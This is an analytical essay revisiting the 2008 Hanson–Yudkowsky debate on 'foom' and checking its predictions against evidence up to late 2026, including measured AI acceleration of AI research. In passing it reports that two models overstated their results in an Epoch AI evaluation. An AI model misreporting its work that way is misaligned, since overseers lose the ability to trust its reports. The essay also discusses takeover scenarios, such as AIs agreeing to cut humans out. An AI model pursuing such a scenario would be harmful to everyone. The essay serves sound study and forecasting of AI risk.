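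Yudkowsky's failure to give a defense is some evidence that he had none. Someone with a strong argument would probably have given it by then, though Yudkowsky was slow to get to the point even when he had one. If the observer therefore gave Hanson's judgment twice the weight of Yudkowsky's, the geometric mean of their estimates would fall from 3.2% to 2.2% and the plain average from 5.5% to 4%. If she favored Yudkowsky by the same margin, for reading Engelbart so carefully or for admitting what he didn't know, they would rise to 4.8% and 7%. Even a preference this strong changes the combined estimate by less than the uncertainty about Yudkowsky's number does.

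### Whether the answer mattered in practice

Both men thought that some people should be working on the problem, so an observer might conclude that she didn't need to pick a winner. Judging by the estimates, she would be mostly right. If half of all fooms would kill everyone, Hanson's 1% implies a 0.5% chance of extinction, and the combined figures of 3.2% and 5.5% imply 1.6% and about 2.8%. In Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction before 2100 was 0.5% for a nanotechnology accident, 1% for nuclear war, which many people were already working to prevent, and 2% for an engineered pandemic.

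The benefit also depends on what the work achieves. If a small research program could remove one-thousandth of a 0.5% risk to the 6.7 billion people alive in 2008, it would save about 33,000 lives on average. With Yudkowsky's 10% chance of foom, it would save ten times as many. A handful of salaries is cheap in either case. But nobody knew whether research in 2008 could remove even a thousandth of the risk, and that uncertainty was larger than the gap between the two men's estimates.

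A chance of 3% to 6% would not justify everything Yudkowsky believed followed from foom. Those odds are too low to treat foom as the normal expectation or to neglect every other future. They also would not justify a private project to build the winning AI first, since such a project could itself start a dangerous race. Hanson said that Yudkowsky should push ahead anyway if he were sure, but an observer who gave foom a 3% chance was far from sure.

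The two men's advice also conflicted on some points. Hanson thought anyone worried about a single winner should want more leaks, common standards and shared ownership among AI developers, because these keep competitors close together. Yudkowsky's institute preferred to keep its most important insights secret. Openness makes the world safer by spreading the gains if foom is unlikely, but if foom is likely, it could give somebody careless the last insight needed to cause it. So a person deciding whether to publish a discovery about AI did need a view on who was right.

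They also disagreed about what would protect people if there were no single winner. Hanson compared AIs to pit bulls, whose owners should have to show they can pay for any harm. He expected insurers who feared claims to insist on testing. He also thought AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that they could hardly exterminate humans without putting those institutions at risk.

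Yudkowsky thought that people keep agreements largely because evolution gave them a sense of honor, which AIs might lack. He argued that AIs that could read one another's source code would have little trouble agreeing to cut "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" out of the system. Hanson replied that he and most economists disagreed, because selfish creatures can cooperate perfectly well if they spend somewhat more on policing. But selfish AIs could keep the peace with each other this way and still exclude people who had nothing to offer them and no means of fighting back. So even an observer who agreed with Hanson that no single project would win had a good reason to want someone working on what AIs would value.

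## How the debate's predictions have fared

By December 2026, no AI project had outgrown the rest of the world, and the world economy was not doubling every month. But Hanson and Yudkowsky had each thought machine intelligence might take most of a century to arrive, so eighteen years without a foom hardly favor either side.

Later events can settle some of the smaller claims Hanson and Yudkowsky made, such as which kind of program would work and what rival projects would be able to copy. These events show whether a claim was true, but not whether it was reasonable in 2008. Someone who bets on rolling a six and wins still had only a one-in-six chance. The smaller claims are useful mainly because a debater who kept getting them right probably had a better picture of AI, so people might trust him more on the questions that are still open.

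### The 2023 scorecard

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the LessWrong writer 1a3orn went through the debate book claim by claim. Using a single document made it harder to pick out either man's best or worst lines, and scoring the two men against each other provided a baseline. 1a3orn considered only claims on which strong evidence had come in, and mostly claims that the men had repeated. 1a3orn judged each claim by whose followers would have been more surprised by the facts. This test suits the debate because neither man had put numbers on most of these claims.

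| Yudkowsky's side of the question | 1a3orn's verdict, 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky, clearly | Settled for Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before brain emulation | Yudkowsky, by a little | All but settled for Yudkowsky |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson, clearly | Disputed |
| One project's improvements will not help others much | Hanson, clearly | Hanson so far, though secrecy could change it |
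| Algorithms matter far more than computing power | Hanson, clearly | Hanson up to about 2020, mixed since |
| The right architecture makes human knowledge unimportant | Too unclear to call | Mixed |
| Simple architectures will work across many domains | Yudkowsky probably never predicted it | True, whoever predicted it |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better, but could see a case for anything from a draw to a big win for Hanson. The two claims about sharing are nearly the same claim, as 1a3orn partly admits by calling the second a mirror of the first. If they are counted as one, Hanson and Yudkowsky each have two clear verdicts in their favor.

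Ben Garfinkel had been harsher on Yudkowsky the year before. He argued in "On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates" that a decade of AI progress had gone against Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden, localized breakthrough that needed little computing power. Yudkowsky thought the same decade had proved him more right than he expected.

### Cyc and brain emulation

Hanson had expected that if knowing a lot mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge. These projects turned out not to need it. By 2011 Hanson had partly backed down, saying that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind.

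Lenat's idea has held up better than his program Cyc. He thought AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, and the first programs that could discuss almost anything had been trained on a large share of everything people have written. But he wrongly thought people would have to enter the knowledge by hand. A commenter on the review argued that Hanson did more than misjudge one project, because anyone who admired Cyc for its many separately built skills should have expected that simply training neural networks on more and more hardware would fail. That is a fair inference from what Hanson wrote, though he never made the prediction himself.

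On emulation, 1a3orn gave Yudkowsky only a small credit, because both men had been so unsure about dates. Nobody has come close to running a copy of a human brain, while AI models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In a later post, *Foom Update*, Hanson wrote that he had learned little from the new AI systems about which technology would arrive first. The miss hurts his record more than 1a3orn's score reflects, because most of the detail in his picture of the future, from wages to revolts, was about emulations.

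### What AI projects share

Yudkowsky expected trading knowledge to be very hard for AIs with different designs, and awkward even for two AIs with the same design. Hanson answered that designs usually converge once people put a technology to serious use.

AI systems did converge. Nearly every leading one is now a neural network, and most use the transformer, a design from 2017. As 1a3orn points out, an improvement to transformers helps with text, speech and images. Developers also reuse one network's internal encodings for new tasks, add vision to language models, and can combine two versions of an image generator by averaging the numbers inside them.

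Commenters disputed that last part. Averaging works only when two networks share a starting point and their early training, so it can't merge the models of rival companies. Another reader credited the whole item to Yudkowsky, arguing that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and throw the old ones away, which should have astonished Hanson. Others replied that hobbyists were already improving small models by training them on text from GPT-4. One suggested that nobody bothered to join language models together because the models were all trained on much the same text.

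The commenters were partly arguing about two different things, learned content and methods. Learned content mostly stays in each company's files, as Yudkowsky expected, unless the company publishes its model. Methods spread through papers, code and people who change jobs. They matter more for foom, because a project can pull far ahead of its rivals only if they can't adopt whatever made it better. So Hanson was most clearly right about the spread of methods, which is also the question closest to the center of the debate.

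The resulting market differs somewhat from the one Hanson described. He had imagined many specialized AIs buying and selling skills, but by 2026 a few companies were selling general models that used the same network to write code, answer legal questions and plan holidays. Improvements did spread between firms, as he had predicted.

### Computing power and algorithms

Yudkowsky's worst miss was about hardware. He had guessed that a desktop from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. The deep-learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program that used graphics chips to train a much larger network than usual. 1a3orn writes that the computing power in training runs then doubled every six months until 2020. That makes sixteen doublings, or a factor of about 65,000. Hanson had approvingly described AI successes as coming when hardware gets cheap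 enough to run old methods "more vigorously", which fits those years well.

Some commenters defended Yudkowsky by asking whether modern chips or modern research papers would have helped more if only one had been sent back to 2008. One thought the papers would have, since nobody then knew what to do with so much computing power. Another observed that a laptop can run a trained language model, even though training it takes a data center. 1a3orn replied that running a fixed, less than human mind on a 2023 computer doesn't support a claim about running a human-level one on a 2008 computer. That reply is right about 2008 hardware, but the commenters had a point that knowledge of how to use so much computing power was scarce.

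The balance has since moved toward algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that were ahead of every other developer's. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho et al., December 2025) had estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year.

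A good 2008 desktop, performing a hundred billion operations a second, would need about thirty million years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If algorithms kept improving sixfold every year, then after about a decade the same desktop could do the job in a year. Nobody knows whether they can improve for that long. But Yudkowsky could have been right that a very efficient method exists and still badly wrong about how people would build AI, because they first found a method that needs far more computation.

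Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test ideas, even when the finished model takes little of it to train. This counts against the old picture of AI coming from a small team in a basement. Projects with enormous data centers are best placed to find better algorithms, and outsiders can see those data centers being built.

### Human knowledge and AlphaGo Zero

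In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying any human games. After three days of playing against itself, it was better than any person. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence for his side. He argued that people had spent centuries working out the tactics of Go, and DeepMind had built a stronger player without using any of that knowledge. In two years, he wrote, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without the kind of self-improvement he had argued about. He also noted that one laboratory had done this with a simple design, rather than with parts from a large market of suppliers.

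Yudkowsky admitted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practice against itself. He also said that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, and had lost money betting against such rapid gains. The episode is therefore a poor test of his foresight, though it could still be evidence for his view.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He had never claimed that people had found all such tools, only that broad abilities require complicated combinations of them. When a reader accused him of being defensive, Hanson asked whether AlphaGo Zero was stronger evidence than the step from N simple tools to N + 1.

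For Go alone that was a good answer. But in the same discussion another reader, who found Hanson's model more convincing, gave two examples of evidence that would move him toward Yudkowsky. One was a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Large language models have since provided much of that record. *Foom Update* itself describes them as relatively simple designs that perform impressively on a wide range of tasks. This is stronger evidence against Hanson than AlphaGo Zero is, because someone on his side named the test before the result was known.

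Language models are also evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that "our accumulated skills are crap", because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. In the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model, 1a3orn counted eighteen authors for the data section, more than for the architecture section. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II also had to start by learning from human games. 1a3orn therefore gave Hanson a fraction of a point, provided that language models turn out to matter more for general intelligence than game-playing programs do.

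By late 2026 that condition looked fairly safe, but one of the supporting arguments no longer held. A commenter in 2023 had favored Hanson partly because AI systems mostly didn't produce new knowledge. In October 2026, as Aaronson described in "The Mathocalypse", OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science. A specialist who had worked on it for years said the proof used a completely new construction. Human writing seems to have been necessary to make the models general, but they have still gone beyond what people knew, at least in subjects where a computer can check the answer.

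### A prediction missing from the book

Yudkowsky later said that he had argued with Hanson about how well one design could cover many domains. He recalled saying that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and yet they design cars. By his account, Hanson thought AIs would need separate training for each domain, which implied that something like GPT-3 should not exist.

1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument. The editors left out many comments, so Yudkowsky may have made it in one of those. He does make a related claim in the book, that an AI able to do biology research at a human level could also learn many other jobs. That is a prediction about the range of the AI's abilities, and it doesn't imply that its design would be simple.

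Yudkowsky said that a few insights, perhaps ten, separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, while Hanson expected that getting there would take thousands of small improvements. 1a3orn thought the facts fitted Hanson's view and cited OpenAI head Sam Altman's description of GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter answered that the first system to do something new is usually full of clumsy fixes that later versions drop. He offered to bet that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4 with very simple code and at most two new ideas.

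Nobody can settle whether progress in AI came from a few deep insights or many small ones without agreeing on how to count ideas. The transformer might be one deep insight, or the last of several hundred adjustments to older networks. One reader remarked, about both Hanson and Yudkowsky, that if people still disagree over how a prediction turned out after the evidence is in, the prediction may have been no better than astrology. The criticism has some merit on this question.

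### How much AI speeds up AI research

In 2008, AI speeding up AI research was hypothetical, but by the end of 2026 people were measuring it. The evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026) that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

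METR found a sharper change at OpenAI. A model's *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before. In "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (November 2026), METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, even though the usual trends implied a slowdown.

These results are the best evidence so far for Yudkowsky's claim that feedback would speed up progress, but they don't yet amount to foom, which he had defined as decades of human progress in weeks or hours. Ten years of progress in two weeks is 260 times the normal pace, or about eight doublings, and Anthropic had achieved one doubling in roughly a year. If each further doubling also takes a year, the remaining seven will take until 2033. If each takes half as long as the one before, all seven will take less than a year. One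 doubling isn't enough to tell which of these is happening, or whether the pace will stay where it is.

The answer depends on which parts of research AI can take over. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Epoch AI reported in "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they had already been exposed to it.

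So AI was speeding up research a good deal before it could match people at inventing methods. Häggström's doubt about bottlenecks applies here. If people still have to find the ideas, and that takes a third of the work, research can get at most three times as fast. A threefold speedup is consistent with Hanson's view, while Yudkowsky's scenario requires AI to find the ideas too.

Many forecasters now think it will. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He had changed his mind over the previous three months, partly because of AI's progress in fields with checkable answers. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, moved its most likely date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, mainly because of METR's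 finding. It adds that most of the evidence still comes from the laboratories themselves.

According to Way Into AI, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought the chance of AIs seizing control in the next twelve months was closer to 10% than to 1%. These happen to be the two figures from 2008, though Christiano was not talking about a single AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano wants developers to pause, and devotes a section of his survey to the many people who remain skeptical. One skeptic, the futurist Ramez Naam, had made his case in September, before METR published its findings. The host of the blog that carried Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) introduced it by describing a "widespread belief" in foom among AI researchers and entrepreneurs. Hanson could no longer safely say, as he could in 2008, that the vast majority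 of specialists would reject such growth rates.

### How close the rivals are

On the public record, the leading companies are very close. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026). The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. In *Foom Update*, Hanson also noted a small gap between the best system of an earlier generation and the next two, and took it as weak evidence against a single runaway winner.

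However, public rankings cover only the models that companies release. Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. This shows a growing gap between the two laboratories and everybody else, but it doesn't show one between the two, and a world with two leaders is still not the one Yudkowsky described. Nobody outside the laboratories can now tell how far apart they are, though.

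The companies are also growing more secretive. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers. Hanson had listed leaks among the things that keep competitors close together. If the most valuable discoveries are about how to make AI do research, and companies start keeping those secret, the scorecard item he won could later count against him.

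A lead can also grow as research speeds up, even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. A rival six months behind is missing half a year of progress at the old pace, and a full year's worth once everyone's pace has doubled. At 260 times the old pace, a rival one week behind is missing what used to be five years of progress. Hanson could answer that the follower's own AI would help it catch up, so the delay should shrink as the pace rises. That seems likely while the followers have nearly as good an AI and nearly as many chips. The two men left open in 2008 whether followers would keep up, and evidence from a period in which people still do much of the research can't settle it.

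The part of the original scenario in which the winning AI goes from weak to overwhelming without warning does look wrong. The companies that might build such an AI today are among the most closely watched in the world, and their models were powerful long before anyone could call them overwhelming. A takeover could still surprise people, but the AI responsible would not have been weak and unnoticed the month before.

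### The paths Yudkowsky ruled out

On 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky listed the ways AI could and could not develop if he was right. AI's actual development has come closest to the path he called disfavored. Developers improved systems that did many things well but didn't rewrite themselves, until those systems reached about average human ability on a wide range of mental work. Yudkowsky had said this would count against him to some degree, and it should, because he expected self-improvement to produce most of the gains in ability.

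The next path he excluded is the most important. He ruled out developers pushing such a system to the level of a very smart human and beyond without it coming to understand its own workings and setting off an intelligence explosion. AI has already surpassed very smart humans in mathematics, but Epoch AI's results suggest that by October 2026 it had not done so in inventing training methods, the ability his argument depends on. His theory is wrong if AI matches the best researchers and progress then continues for years at roughly a human pace. If an intelligence explosion follows within months instead, he was right about the most important thing in the debate, however many of the earlier steps he got wrong.

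He also ruled out Hanson's economy of specialized AIs that trade skills and take off together. The AIs that have appeared aren't specialized, and the economy hasn't taken off. Hanson's growth curves have also matched events poorly. His preferred model from 1998 implied that growth would by now be heading toward about 11% a year, but world output has kept growing at roughly 3%.

1a3orn concluded that Hanson's economic abstractions held up surprisingly well, and that people should avoid relying on ideas that haven't yet made good predictions. The growth curves support that advice, though they count against Hanson. He did well when he borrowed from ordinary economics, which led him to expect common standards and improvements that spread, but the sequence of growth modes he devised himself predicted wrongly.

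### What the two men came to think

Hanson has barely changed his view on foom. After reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, he wrote that he still could not see how one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could out-innovate the rest of the world, which was already trying as hard as it could. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry was coming and would involve iron, and picturing a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a later version of the argument from Hanson's book on emulations.

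Hanson revised his dates in the wrong direction, pushing them later. In 2008 he thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century. In 2014 he wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, he put human-level AI at least a century away and perhaps several. He saw no difference between the current boom and earlier ones. In a later recap, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes, he expected the economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries". He also expected the transition to take about a decade, rather than the few years he had predicted in 2008, and to end with output doubling every few months rather than every week to month.

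Hanson comes closest to a concession in *Foom Update*. He allowed that the new systems suggested "a substantial influence of architecture on system performance", though perhaps no more than in earlier AI. He stressed that they had done essentially no self-improvement. That was true when he wrote it, but it is no longer a safe assumption about how companies build such systems.

In 2023 Hanson doubted foom because he considered three things rare: very uneven advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that a single project keeps secret for long. A technology that improves abilities across the board now exists. People are arguing about the other two.

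Hanson doubts foom, but he is not an optimist in the usual sense. 1a3orn first gave Hanson's chance of doom as under 1%. After a reader objected that Hanson had put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at about 30%, 1a3orn added a note that Hanson and Yudkowsky seem to mean different things by "doom". Hanson has also described AIs as humanity's "mind children" and objected to demands for total control over them. Most of the twelve posts he published between 18 September and 26 October 2026 were about morality and cultural change, and only one, "Don't Other AIs", had AI in its title.

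Yudkowsky has changed his mind about how AI would advance. In a 2021 discussion, he said that reality had turned out "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer", because simple designs had generalized so well and improved so fast with more computing power. He called this a very unpleasant surprise. He now thought abilities could grow quickly before any foom began, and found it more plausible that AI would spend a while at an interesting level short of superintelligence.

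Yudkowsky's claim to have been more right than he knew is fair about generality and about how fast a simple method can improve. But it leaves out that the same facts weaken his case for self-improvement as the mechanism. If hardware and human engineers can take AI most of the way, the progress seen so far did not require self-improvement, and Hanson, not Yudkowsky, had stressed hardware. Yudkowsky still predicted in his talks with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that an AI well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the quickest mathematicians of the last century, would certainly go foom, though he said he was less sure about anything lower.

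Yudkowsky has reversed his position on what to do about self-improving AI. In 2008 he hoped to build the first one, but by 2023 he was calling for an international ban on large clusters of AI chips. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, roughly the first two-thirds retell the story that Yudkowsky and others had worked out on blogs and mailing lists, mostly between 2005 and 2008.
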